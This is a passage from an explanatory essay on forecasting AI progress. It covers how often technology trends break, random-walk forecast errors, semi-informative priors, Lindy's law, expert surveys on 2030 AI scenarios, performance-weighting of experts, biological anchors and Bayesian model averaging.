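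AI Impacts found 88 jumps in 20 of the 38 trends. Of these, 39 were large, but only 14 were both large and robust. Ten events, including nuclear weapons and the first transatlantic telegraph cable, produced all 14. The average trend had one large, robust jump per thousand years. AI Impacts treats its frequencies as a loose upper bound because it picked trends that looked likely to jump.

A yearly chance of 0.1% would barely change a forecast. But AI forecasters worry about a different kind of trend break. At the rate before April 2024, a jump of ten years' progress would be 80 ECI points in a single step, four times the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The near-doubling of the rate of progress in 2024 would not have been counted.

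The study also describes some lasting changes in the rate of progress, which are closer to what the forecaster needs:

| Trend | Around the time of | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest superconducting temperature | A new ceramic material, 1987 | 0.41 kelvin a year | 5.7 kelvin a year |
| Airspeed record | The Fairey Delta 2 aircraft, 1956 | 16 mph a year | 129 mph a year |
| Land speed record | The first jet-propelled vehicle | 1.8 mph a year | 164 mph a year |
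| Books produced in Western Europe | The printing press | Doubling in 104 years | Doubling in 43 years |

All four changes are larger than the one in AI in 2024. We can't use them to estimate the yearly chance of such a change, because the group was looking for jumps and mentions changes of rate only in passing. In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) suspects that the change of rate is often the more basic event and the jump just its beginning. In her example, Egyptian pyramid builders broke the height record five times in about a hundred years, and then nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years. A forecaster who had correctly spotted the acceleration would still have been badly wrong about the next century.

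The number of jumps in a trend depends on the curve the forecaster expected. Between 1637 and 1876, the tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest ships jumped eleven times relative to linear or exponential growth, but never relative to a hyperbola, which climbs ever more steeply towards a fixed date. So someone who expects AI progress to be superexponential will find fewer breaks in the same data than someone who expects a steady exponential.

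### Forecast errors that already include the breaks

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, avoid having to define a break. They collected the yearly costs of 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs were clearly falling. For each one, they made forecasts from past dates, using only the previous six years of data, and compared them with the actual costs. This gave them 6,391 forecasts, looking up to 20 years ahead. They didn't model breaks, but the breaks in the data contribute to the forecast errors.

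Their model is a random walk with drift. If y is the logarithm of the cost, then

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

where μ, the drift, is the average yearly change and nₜ is a random shock with standard deviation K. In a model that scatters points around a fixed line, a good year says nothing about the level of later years. In a random walk, every shock shifts the starting point for all later years, so errors pile up. If the forecaster estimates the drift from m yearly changes, the average squared error after τ years is roughly

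K² (τ + τ²/m)

The τ term comes from the accumulated shocks and the τ²/m term from the error in the estimated drift. With m = 5, the typical error is 1.1 K after one year, 3.2 K after five and 5.5 K after ten. The actual squared errors grew with time as predicted but were about twice as large. The model matched them once Farmer and Lafond let part of each year's shock carry over into the next.

They conclude that breaks happen, but are not so large or common that forecasting fails. For periods of up to 11 years, they found no significant bias in either direction. Beyond that, progress was slightly slower than forecast, although few of their series are long enough to test this. This slowdown is a weak reason to lean towards slower progress in forecasts for the late 2030s, but not in forecasts for next year.

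The random walk also made better forecasts on average than a line with scatter around it, the model Epoch uses for its ECI prediction interval. In Farmer and Lafond's data, K was 48% of the yearly rate of progress for transistors, 55% for hard disks and 84% for memory chips. If the same proportions held for an index that rises by 15 points a year, the standard deviation of the nine-month forecast would be 6 to 11 points, compared with about 4 for the mixture with a 90% weight on the present rate.

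The comparison exaggerates the risk, because prices can rise as well as fall, while the frontier ECI is a record and can't fall. But it suggests that counting distinct breaks misses part of the risk. Progress can also drift away from the trend line through a series of ordinary shocks, none of which would count as a break.

If two extrapolations of AI progress agree, this is only weak evidence that the trend will hold, because both can be wrong in the same way. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares the errors of cost forecasts based on Wright's law, which uses cumulative production, with those of forecasts based on the date alone. In the vast majority of cases, both methods missed in the same direction and by a similar amount.

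### Two slowdowns in computer chips

For decades, processors got faster as the number of transistors on a chip doubled regularly, a trend known as Moore's law. Then clock speeds, the number of cycles a processor completes per second, almost stopped rising because the chips grew too hot. Intel sold a 3.8 gigahertz processor in 2004, and its fastest desktop chip twenty years later reached about 6 gigahertz, less than double. Transistor counts kept growing, and manufacturers used the extra transistors to put several processing cores on each chip. A forecaster therefore saw a sharp break in the trend if they followed clock speeds but not if they followed transistor counts.

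Moore's law slowed gradually. In 2015 Intel's chief executive said that a doubling now took closer to two and a half years than two. The same proportional slowdown would reduce the ECI's growth from 15 points a year to 12, which is still within the present-rate scenario of the worked example.

People remember both cases because the trends broke, so a forecaster can't use them to estimate how often trends break. They are better evidence of how large a break can be. The reductions ranged from a fifth of the growth rate to nearly all of it.

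### A better starting guess

Davidson's semi-informative priors are the developed form of Laplace's rule. (A prior is a probability that one assigns before looking at the evidence.) Instead of accepting a 50% chance for the first step, the forecaster estimates it from reference classes. Three other choices remain: when to start counting, what counts as one trial, and how strongly to hold the initial estimate. If the first trial has a chance of 1/N, the chance of success after n failures is

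1 / (N + n/v)

The number of "virtual successes", imaginary successes that the forecaster adds to the record, is v. With a larger v, real failures lower the estimated chance of success more slowly. When N = 2 and v = 1, the formula is Laplace's rule for a record without successes.

Davidson used it to estimate when AGI will arrive. One reference class was ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build. Its 11 examples took a median of 75 years. Based on this and three other classes, Davidson chose a 1/300 chance of AGI in the first year and considered anything from 1/1000 to 1/100 reasonable. The 1/300 figure gave a 4% chance of AGI by 2036, compared with 20% under Laplace's rule.

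The choice of trial changed the estimate almost as much. The estimate was 8% with researchers' working years as trials and 15% with increases in compute, because Davidson expected both to grow quickly. Davidson then combined the three versions, giving each an initial weight of 30% and leaving 10% for the possibility that AGI never arrives. The combined estimate was about 8%.

The method carries over to trend breaks, which can happen more than once. After k breaks in n years, the chance for the next year is

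(k + v) / (n + vN)

With v = 1 and one break in seven years, the result depends heavily on the starting guess:

| Chance of a break in the first year, before any data | Chance for the next year |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace's rule) | 22% |
| 1 in 10 | 12% |
| 1 in 20 | 7% |
| 1 in 50 | 4% |

Switching from yearly to monthly steps changed the answer by a few percentage points, but a different starting guess can cut it to a sixth. The starting guess is also the least certain input. Davidson calls all the arguments from reference classes fairly weak and thinks others could reasonably reach figures three times higher or lower.

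On the forum LessWrong, a reader of *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* called the method useless because AGI research has no clear-cut "first trial" and so no sensible probability for one. This matters less for trend breaks, since a trend can break in any year. A more serious problem is that the chance of a break may change over time. A comment in *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* makes this point about AGI, which presumably becomes more likely as technology improves. The chance of an acceleration may likewise rise once AI systems do much of the research, and counting past years cannot show this. Davidson concedes that a constant chance is unrealistic, but argues that the inputs affect the results far more than this assumption does.

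Few forecasters would rely on precedent alone. In a January 2023 review of timelines for transformative AI, Epoch AI's staff weighted five models. On average, they gave 0.28 to Davidson's, which is based on precedent, and 0.50 to one that estimates how much compute such an AI would need and when developers could afford it.

### The age of the trend

A forecaster who has no count of breaks can still use the trend's age. Lindy's law holds that things which don't wear out, such as technologies, can be expected to last about as long again as they have already lasted. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), a paper on how long detectable traces of alien technology might last, derives the distribution that this implies. If the average remaining life is always proportional to age, lifetimes follow a power law. When the average remaining life equals the age T, the chance of lasting another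 t years is

(T / (T + t))²

*The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an essay by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten, argues against a common reply to AI forecasts, that all exponentials eventually become sigmoids (S-shaped curves that level off). Alexander agrees, but points out that we can't tell from this when they will. The United Nations repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates were about to level off, and they kept falling. Energy forecasters made the same mistake about the growth of solar power year after year. In early 2026 a team from the Wharton business school fitted several curves to METR's time horizons, and the next model released departed from the path they considered likely.

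These cases show that forecasters have repeatedly been wrong to expect a trend to bend soon. Alexander picked forecasts that had failed, so the cases can't be used to estimate how often trends do bend. His essay also includes a trend that levelled off, the airspeed record, which has stayed at about 3,500 kilometres an hour.

For people who regard AI progress as a complete mystery, Alexander recommends Lindy's law. The scaling era is about seven years old, so the trend should last about another seven, and the chance that it ends within two years is 22%. (The match with the 22% from Laplace's rule, which was for one year, is a coincidence.) The two-year figure is correct if seven years is the median remaining life, because the chance that a trend of age T lasts another t years is then T / (T + t), or 7/9. If seven years is the average, as in Lindy's law, that fraction is squared, and the chance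 that the trend ends within two years is 40%.

The starting date matters just as much. Alexander says to count from the last time the trend changed shape, which in Epoch's fit was April 2024 rather than 2019. That makes the present trend two and a half years old in October 2026, and even the median version gives a 44% chance that it ends within two years. The argument from age is a good answer to someone who is sure the curve is about to bend, but it gives little reason to be sure the trend will continue.

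*Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* criticises a rule of this kind that the astrophysicist Richard Gott proposed. The rule gives Gott, at the age of 46, a one-in-three chance of living past 139. We know how long people live, and a forecaster should include such knowledge from the start. AI forecasters also know that the cost of training can't nearly triple every year for long. Lindy's law therefore probably overstates the chance that the trend lasts for decades, even if it is reasonable for the next year or two.

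### Which class, and which direction

A forecaster can get very different rates from the same study by choosing a different class of trends. AI Impacts found an average of 4.6 jumps per trend for features of products, such as the size of ships, but only 0.3 for measures closer to a product's purpose, such as the amount of cotton a worker could clean in a day. The computing power of the largest AI model resembles the size of a ship, while a benchmark score is meant to measure how well the model works. Neither class is clearly right, so a careful forecaster works out the weight under both and reports the range.

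*Observed patterns around major technological advancements* raises the same problem in another form. Ships and buildings are the right comparison if AI advances mainly by scaling up what already exists, while lasers and nuclear weapons are the right comparison if it depends on new principles. Reasoning training could fit either comparison, since it was a new method that developers then scaled up very quickly.

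Using only AI trends would avoid the choice, but there are too few. The ECI and METR's time horizon largely measure the same models, so a break in both is still one event. AI Impacts studied two AI trends, chess ratings from 1984 to 2018 and image recognition around 2012, and found no jump of ten years or more in either. With one break in seven years, Sevilla and Erdil's assumptions give the 23% average for the yearly chance of a break, but the 90% interval runs from 5% to 49%.

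A break rate also doesn't distinguish upward breaks from downward ones. AI Impacts counted only upward jumps, the famous chip cases are both slowdowns, and AI's one recent break was an acceleration. A forecaster therefore needs separate counts, but applying Laplace's rule to each makes the total too high, because each count adds an imaginary break. One upward break in seven years gives 2/9 and no downward break gives 1/9, for a total of 33% instead of 22%. Splitting one imaginary break equally between the two directions restores the total, with about 17% for an upward break and about 6% for a downward one.

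In the worked example, the same split gives the doubled rate a weight of about 7%, the slower scenarios together between 2% and 3%, and the present rate about 90%. These weights put the chance of a score above 172 at about 9%, compared with 2% for the single trend and 15% for the example's invented weights. The three-to-one ratio in favor of acceleration comes entirely from the 2024 break. If that break had been a slowdown, the weights would favor slower progress by the same ratio.

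## Weights from expert judgement

Counting past breaks leaves out current facts, such as the chips companies have ordered and the methods laboratories are trying. People who follow the field know some of this, so a forecaster can ask them for the weights.

The direct way is to describe the scenarios and ask how probable each one is. The forecaster can also ask what value the quantity would have under each scenario, which supplies the components too. If the experts then give an overall forecast, the answers can be checked against one another. With two scenarios whose mean forecasts are μ₁ and μ₂, and an overall mean of μ, the weight of the second scenario has to be

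w₂ = (μ − μ₁) / (μ₂ − μ₁)

An expert who expects economic growth of 2% without a breakthrough in AI, 6% with one and 3% overall is implicitly giving the breakthrough a 25% probability. If the same expert says 10% when asked directly, at least one of the answers is wrong. Comparing the implied and direct probabilities is a weak check when the growth forecasts for the two scenarios are close. If they are 2% and 3%, rounding the overall forecast by 0.1 percentage points changes the implied probability by 10 percentage points.

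### Slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) put all these questions to 69 economists, 52 AI specialists (27 in industry and 25 in policy research), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. Superforecasters are people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026.

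The team contacted 4,866 experts, and 147 of them (3%) finished a questionnaire that took eight hours on average. The economists who took part were younger, more often European and less cited than those invited. The team reweighted their answers by experience and continent, which made little difference. But this couldn't correct for differences in opinion, and people with strong views on AI may have been more willing to spend eight hours on the questionnaire.

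The scenarios describe what AI systems can do at the end of 2030, whether or not anyone has adopted them. A capability counts only if the system is as reliable as a human professional and costs no more than the professional's 2025 salary for the same working time. The table summarizes the descriptions.

| Field | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Writes literature reviews like a capable PhD student, rarely solves hard problems | Runs laboratories with human assistants and makes rapid improvements, but no revolutions | Completes years of research in days, weeks or months |
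| Software | Handles about half of freelance jobs that take a person 8 hours | Handles almost all freelance jobs of up to 5 days | No human freelancer does better |
| Writing | Respectable short stories | Novels that a publisher would accept with normal editing | Novels of prize-winning quality |
| Office work | Books a family holiday | Manages projects lasting several days | Runs companies like a highly competent chief executive |
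| Cars | Improved, but can't drive everywhere | Drive anywhere a person can | Also far safer than human drivers, and go off-road |
| Household robots | Load a dishwasher in some homes, slowly and with occasional help | Do it in any American home as fast as most people | Work in any home in the world and repair the plumbing too |

Respondents imagined a panel of experts voting at the end of 2030 on which scenario best matched the world. They gave the probability that each scenario would get the most votes. Only one scenario can win, ties aside, so it makes sense for the probabilities to add up to one even if real progress mixes elements of several scenarios. However, each probability also depends on how the panel would judge that mix.

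On average, the economists gave slow progress a 38.6% chance, moderate progress 47.4% and rapid progress 14.0%. The superforecasters gave 45.0%, 42.4% and 12.6%, and the public 40.8%, 41.0% and 18.1%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the study for general readers, reports that the AI specialists gave moderate and rapid progress a combined 62% on average, compared with 61% for the economists.

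Individuals differed far more than groups did. A quarter of the economists gave rapid progress a probability of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. A forecaster who relied on one economist could easily have given the scenario a third of the weight that another economist would have.

The Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers. Its members answered a shortened version of the questionnaire in February 2026. The table compares the median answers, which don't have to add up to 100%.

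| Group | Slow: main survey | Slow: LEAP | Moderate: main survey | Moderate: LEAP | Rapid: main survey | Rapid: LEAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 39.9% | 25% | 50% | 50% | 10% | 20% |
| AI specialists | 30% | 20% | 50% | 55% | 15% | 23% |
| Superforecasters | 40.5% | 26% | 46% | 54% | 10% | 15% |
| Public | 30% | 28% | 45% | 49% | 19% | 20% |

LEAP's computer scientists, who had no counterpart in the main survey, gave rapid progress a median of 15%.

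Karger and colleagues see early evidence here that people expect faster progress than before, but they note that the two samples differ. An older LEAP result favours the difference in samples as the explanation. In June 2025, before the main survey began, LEAP's experts already expected 22.3% of such a panel to vote for rapid progress. The questions weren't identical, so this result isn't conclusive, but it is a reason not to read the table as a doubling of the economists' estimate within a few months.

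### The pull of the middle scenario

The main survey showed respondents LEAP's June 2025 result before they answered. LEAP's experts had expected 29.8% of the votes to go to slow progress, 47.9% to moderate and 22.3% to rapid. The economists' average for moderate progress was 47.4%.

That is suspiciously close, because the two numbers measure different things. The LEAP figures are expected shares of the vote, while the survey asked for each scenario's chance of winning it. Someone certain that the votes would split 30, 48 and 22 should have given moderate progress a 100% chance. The match could still be a coincidence, since half the economists gave moderate progress either less than 31.5% or more than 64.5%, and their averages for the other two scenarios were well away from LEAP's. But seeing a number first is well known to draw people's answers towards it, and the economists saw vote shares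 before being asked for chances of winning.

The middle scenario also has the advantage of collecting uneven forecasts. Suppose an economist expects software to match the rapid scenario by 2030 but household robots to match the slow one. The economist will probably choose the moderate scenario because neither extreme fits, even though neither prediction is moderate. Most respondents who departed from the scenario descriptions expected faster progress in thinking tasks and slower progress in robotics.

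The software descriptions were also close to what AI could already do when the survey ran. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a time horizon less than one doubling short of the slow scenario's eight hours. If time horizons doubled every four to seven months, they would pass eight hours between February and April 2026, almost five years before the imaginary vote. The match is loose because METR's tasks aren't freelance jobs and the scenario adds conditions on cost, but "slow" in this survey can hardly mean slow progress in software.

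For the same reason, the 38.6% is not a suitable weight for the slower scenarios in the worked example. The frontier ECI could keep rising by 15 points a year while robots still struggled with dishwashers, and the panel might well vote for slow progress. A forecaster who wants weights for the ECI has to ask experts about the ECI, for example by giving them the worked example's four intervals of growth rates.

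Using four intervals reduces the temptation to favour the middle one, because no single interval is in the middle. Collecting each expert's answer before showing them anyone else's also helps. The forecaster can test whether the choice of intervals still affects the answers by giving half the experts a different set and comparing the probabilities the two groups assign to the same range.

### From conditional forecasts to one forecast

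Karger and colleagues also asked for economic forecasts, once overall and once under each scenario. The table gives the economists' median answers. The "weighted" column is the average of the three scenario medians, each weighted by the economists' average probability for that scenario.

| Quantity | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Weighted | Overall forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly GDP growth, 2025–2029 | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
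| Yearly GDP growth, 2045–2049 | 2.0% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 2.6% | 2.5% |
| Labour force participation, start of 2030 | 61.5% | 60.7% | 59.3% | 60.8% | 61.0% |
| Labour force participation, start of 2050 | 59.2% | 57.0% | 55.0% | 57.6% | 58.3% |

The agreement is good, given that a weighted average of medians needn't equal the median of the mixture. Some of it comes from the procedure, because the team checked each person's answers for contradictions and invited people to revise them.

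The weights make little difference to these forecasts. With the LEAP economists' median weights, scaled to add up to one, forecast growth to 2029 is 2.6% instead of 2.5%, even though the rapid scenario gets one and a half times its previous weight. The economists don't expect even very capable AI to change growth much within five years. They mentioned the decades that electricity and computers took to raise productivity, and shortages of energy and chips.

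Combining several people's conditional forecasts takes more care than combining one person's. In an invented example from the paper, forecaster A gives rapid progress 40% and expects 8% growth if it happens, while forecaster B gives it 10% and expects 6%. If both count equally, the pooled weight is 25%. The pooled growth forecast for the rapid scenario isn't the simple average of 7%, however. A supplies four fifths of the probability of that scenario, so A's forecast gets four fifths of the say:

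(0.4 × 8 + 0.1 × 6) / (0.4 + 0.1) = 7.6%

In general, forecaster j's share in a scenario's component is proportional to vⱼpⱼ, where vⱼ is the forecaster's weight and pⱼ is the probability they give the scenario. Averaging the conditional forecasts equally would ignore the connection between how likely forecasters think a scenario is and how much growth they expect in it. In the example, this would lower the overall growth forecast from 3.6% to 3.4%.

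The team asked for the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles only for the overall forecast and the rapid scenario. It worked out the distribution for the slow and moderate scenarios together by subtracting the rapid scenario from the overall distribution, which sometimes gave an impossible result. For example, someone might give an overall growth forecast with a mean of 2.5% and a standard deviation of 1 point, and a 20% chance to a scenario with mean growth of 5%. That scenario alone contributes 0.2 × 2.5² = 1.25 to the variance, but the overall variance is only 1. For growth to 2029, the team discarded 7% of the economists' distributions and 38% of the public's for this reason. The fitted curves may explain some cases, but many people evidently give a dramatic scenario substantial weight and then fail to account for it when they state their overall uncertainty.

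Differences between scenarios account for only 5% of the variance in the economists' forecasts of growth to 2029, compared with nearly 80% in the worked example for the ECI. The rapid scenario raises mean growth by only about one percentage point, less than the uncertainty within either component. Forecasters should therefore spend more effort on the components than on the weights for GDP, and more on the weights for capabilities.

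Karger and colleagues find that disagreement about growth within a scenario makes up 16% of the variance, and disagreement about which scenario will happen only 0.3%. They infer that economists mostly disagree about what capable AI would do to the economy. This contradicts Cunningham's (2025) earlier argument that the dispute is about how capable AI will become.

Vague scenarios weaken this inference. If two economists imagine different AI systems when they read "rapid", their disagreement about AI will look like disagreement about economics. The team acknowledges this problem but considers it small, because the written explanations suggested that people understood the scenarios in similar ways. The gap between 16% and 0.3% is large, but the survey has no question that measures how much of it comes from the wording.

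### Weighting experts by their record

So far every expert has had equal weight, apart from the correction for who took part. In *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991), the mathematician Roger Cooke proposed an alternative known as the classical model. Experts first answer "seed" questions to which the analyst knows the answers, or soon will. Their performance on these determines their weight on the questions that matter.

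For each seed question, an expert gives a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile. These divide the possible answers into four ranges, which should contain the truth 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. Call these shares pᵢ, and call the shares actually observed over N questions sᵢ. The distance between them is

I = Σᵢ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would show a distance at least this large by chance. For a reasonable number of questions, it is approximately the upper-tail probability of a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, evaluated at 2NI.

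Suppose there are 20 questions. An expert with 1, 9, 9 and 1 answers in the four ranges gets the full score of 1. An expert with 3, 7, 7 and 3 gets 0.10, having missed the 90% interval six times instead of the expected two. An expert with 5 in each range gets about 0.0001.

Scoring experts on calibration alone would reward ranges that contain the true value the right share of the time but are too wide to be useful. Cooke therefore multiplies the calibration score by an information score, which measures how much narrower the expert's distributions are than a flat one over the whole plausible range. Experts whose calibration falls below a cutoff get no weight. Information scores usually differ between experts by a factor of a few and calibration scores by factors of hundreds or thousands, so experts can't make up for bad calibration by giving narrow ranges.

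Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the Classical Model of structured expert judgment*, tested the method on 33 professional studies. Weighting experts by performance beat equal weights in 32 of them when they scored it on the same seed questions they had used to set the weights, which is an easy test to pass. It still beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 when they set the weights with 80% of the seed questions and scored the result on the rest.

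Performance weighting succeeded because it produced narrower distributions. On the new questions, the performance-weighted forecasts were much more informative than the equally weighted ones but somewhat less well calibrated. That is a good trade-off for many engineering problems. It is less attractive to someone worried about a trend break, because narrowing a forecast removes probability mostly from the tails.

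AI forecasting also has few seed questions. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Karger and colleagues did include five short-term questions with percentiles, but four are about the American economy, such as inflation in March 2026. Only the fifth, on the leading AI company's annual recurring revenue at the end of 2026, concerns AI. They also set a short quiz on the state of AI. One item was the length of software tasks that AI systems could complete, and the right answer at the time was "a few hours". Such a quiz measures how closely respondents follow AI, but not how well they know the limits of their own knowledge.

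Better seed questions would resemble the forecast and resolve within months. Experts could give percentiles for the top ECI score at the end of next quarter, the time horizon of a laboratory's next flagship model, or the big technology companies' next quarterly investment. LEAP's forecasts of benchmark scores could also be used.

The calibration score treats the questions as independent, but one unexpectedly strong model can push twenty benchmark scores above every expert's 95th percentile in the same week. Each expert would then be marked wrong twenty times for a single surprise. Spreading the questions over several quarters and subjects reduces this problem, but the calibration scores then take longer to obtain.

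The other, more serious difficulty is that experts who always extend the trend will get the best scores while it is steady, so their weight will peak just before a break. Some of the seed questions should therefore come from periods in which trends did break. Experts remember what happened to AI in 2024, so the analyst would have to use technologies the experts don't know well and hide the names.

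Superforecasters are a rough substitute, since they have already passed such a test, though mostly on geopolitics. Using only their answers would lower the weight of rapid progress from the economists' 14.0% to 12.6%. Weighting by track record matters much more within a group, where individual answers differ more.

### Biological anchors

Forecasters can also weight models by judgement. The best-known mixture of this kind in AI forecasting is *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. TAI is transformative AI, which would change the economy as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train such a system, using comparisons with biology that she called anchors. Each anchor gives one component of the mixture, and she weighted the components by her own judgement.

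| Anchor | What it compares training with | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The computation in a human brain from birth to adulthood | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Training a brain-sized network on tasks with quick feedback | 20% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same, with slower feedback | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same, with very slow feedback | 15% |
| Genome | Training a network with about as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10% |
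| Evolution | All the computation in animals' brains over the course of evolution | 10% |
| None of these | | 10% |

The horizon here is how long a system has to work on a task before it finds out whether it did well. When feedback is slower, the system has to do more work to learn each lesson.

The anchors disagree enormously. According to Epoch AI, the estimates run from about 10²⁴ operations at the low end of the lifetime anchor to 10⁵² at the high end of the evolution anchor. Cotra then projected how much compute a developer could afford each year, given cheaper chips, bigger budgets and better algorithms. If Rᵢ is the compute required according to anchor i, the chance that training is affordable by year t is

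P(t) = Σᵢ wᵢ P(Rᵢ ≤ affordable compute in year t)

The result was an 8% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, with a median of 2052.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the dangers of AI, rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (2021). He argued that brains and AI systems use computation differently, so the amount a brain uses is almost no guide to the amount an AI system needs. The amount an AI system needs also falls whenever researchers find a better method. He pointed out that the roboticist Hans Moravec had used a similar comparison in 1988 to predict human-level machines by about 2010.

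If Yudkowsky is right, better weights wouldn't have helped, because all six anchors share the premise he attacks. An objection like his belongs in the 10% assigned to "none of these". But that 10% needs its own distribution, because the forecast depends heavily on whether it represents more compute than any anchor suggests or far less, thanks to a method nobody has thought of.

Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the required compute every two to three years. From 2012 to 2023, the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance actually halved about every eight months. Over ten years, a halving every two and a half years reduces the requirement 16-fold, while a halving every eight months reduces it about 33,000-fold, a difference of a factor of about 2,000. Progress on fixed performance levels may not carry over fully to a system that doesn't yet exist, so the error in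 Cotra's assumption could be smaller.

This error is in the direction Yudkowsky argued, though it doesn't prove his stronger claim that the anchors are useless. It also shifted every component the same way, so a debate with Cotra over whether the genome anchor deserved a weight of 10% or 15% would have focused on the wrong number.

Cotra revised the forecast two years later, moving the median from 2052 to 2040. Epoch AI attributes the change partly to a less demanding definition of transformative AI and partly to more confidence that scaling up deep learning would be enough, neither of which is a change in the biological estimates.

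### Weights over published forecasts

A forecaster can also weight whole models built by different people. For Epoch AI's 2023 review of timelines, each staff member judged how likely it was that a model's assumptions and method were essentially accurate. Epoch then scaled each person's answers to add up to one and averaged them across staff.

| Model | Average weight | Chance of transformative AI by 2050 | Median |
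|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | 0.50 | 47% | 2052 |
| Davidson's semi-informative priors | 0.28 | 11% | After 2100 |
| Past transitions to faster economic growth | 0.16 | 8% | After 2100 |
| Counting the insights still needed | 0.03 | 8% | After 3000 |
| Copying a human brain in software | 0.03 | 25% | 2064 |
| Weighted average | | 27% | 2089 |

The staff disagreed considerably about the weights. One gave biological anchors 0.42 and Davidson's model 0.50, while another gave them 0.83 and 0.08. With the figures in the table, the chance of transformative AI by 2050 is about 26% under the first set of weights and about 41% under the second. Epoch AI warns that the average depends heavily on such subjective choices and advises readers not to take the weights literally as probabilities.

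That advice is sound, because the models aren't mutually exclusive. Davidson's model gives a forecast based on precedent, before considering the technology itself, while biological anchors take the technology into account. Both could be good answers to their own questions. The weights therefore can't be the probabilities that one model is true and the others false, and it isn't clear what else they could be probabilities of. Scaling them to add up to one also leaves no weight for the possibility that all five models are wrong. Cotra's mixture allowed for that possibility, and when it became a component of Epoch's, half the weight still rested on her anchors.

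The staff separately weighted five human forecasts. The largest weight, 0.40, went to Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with strong records, and 0.23 went to the forecasting website Metaculus. Together, the five forecasts gave a 57% chance by 2050 and a median of 2045, which is 44 years earlier than the weighted models' median. The review used different averaging rules for the two groups, but most of the gap existed before averaging, since all five human forecasts had medians between 2039 and 2060.

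People who had the models available mostly expected AI sooner than the models predicted. They may have known something that the models left out, or they may have been caught up in the excitement of 2022. Estimates have since moved closer to theirs. Sarma and colleagues report that by early 2026 the central estimates from prediction markets and compute-based models were in the 2030s. This doesn't yet show that their judgement was better, because later forecasts can share the mistakes of earlier ones and the event hasn't happened.

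### Experts who have read the same things

Cotra appears twice in Epoch's review, as the builder of a model and as one of the five people whose judgement the staff weighted. Her personal forecast came from an updated version of the same model, and the other forecasters knew her work. Averaging all ten forecasts therefore counts some of the evidence several times.

Surveys have the same problem in a form that is harder to see. If n experts have errors with the same standard deviation σ, and each pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is

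σ² (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If their errors were independent, averaging the forecasts of 69 economists would reduce the error variance to 1/69 of a single economist's. With a correlation of 0.5 between errors, averaging reduces it only to about half, roughly what two independent experts would achieve. Nobody has measured the correlation for the 2030 scenario probabilities, but it can't be small, because the respondents saw the same LEAP results and charts of past economic data in the questionnaire and read about the same model releases elsewhere. The similar averages of the four groups therefore support a weight of 13% to 18% on rapid progress less strongly than four separate surveys might suggest.

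Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about AI. Some of this disagreement comes from differing definitions, but much of it remains when the definitions are fixed. Averaging the experts' judgements helps with these personal differences, but it doesn't correct an error that everyone has taken from the same source.

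The wording of the question is one such source. Sarma and colleagues report that rephrasing a question in surveys of AI researchers can shift the median date by 10 to 15 years. A larger sample would have measured the effect of either phrasing more precisely without removing it. The median date for machines that outperform people at every task also moved 13 years earlier between two surveys a year apart.

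A forecaster who can consult only a few more experts should choose people whose information differs, such as a chip supplier, an engineer who trains models and someone who schedules power connections for data centres. Asking each expert what evidence moved their estimate shows which estimates rest on the same benchmark chart, and the forecaster can give those the combined weight of one estimate.

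## Weights from secondary models: rival curves and models of what drives progress

A secondary model is any model other than the main trend line that helps a forecaster judge how probable each scenario is. Experts' mental models serve a similar purpose, but nobody else can inspect them. A secondary model may be another curve through the same data, such as one that bends where the trend line is straight. Or it may describe what drives progress, such as compute and research labour, so that the forecaster can estimate how the trend would respond if those drivers changed.

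### Weighting curves by their fit

Bayesian model averaging treats each curve as a hypothesis. The forecaster gives it a prior probability, multiplies this by the probability that the curve gave to the data, and scales the results to add up to one. The probability of the data has to be an average over all the values that the curve's parameters could take, which is laborious to compute. A common shortcut is the Bayesian information criterion:

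BIC = m ln n − 2 ln L

Here L is the likelihood of the data under the best-fitting version of the curve, m is the number of parameters and n the number of data points. Lower is better, and

weight ∝ prior × exp(−BIC/2)

With equal priors, a BIC gap of 2 gives odds of e to 1, or about 2.7 to 1, and a gap of 10 gives about 150 to 1. The term m ln n penalizes extra parameters, because a curve with more of them always fits the past at least as well.

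Suppose a forecaster has twelve frontier models and wants to compare a straight line with two joined lines. The joined lines need two more parameters, a second slope and the date of the break, which add a penalty of 2 ln 12, or about 5 BIC points. The joined lines have to reduce the sum of squared errors by about a third to get the same weight as the straight line, and by 60% to get 20 times its weight. Two useless parameters would reduce it by about a fifth by chance alone, and by more if the break date is chosen to fit the data best.

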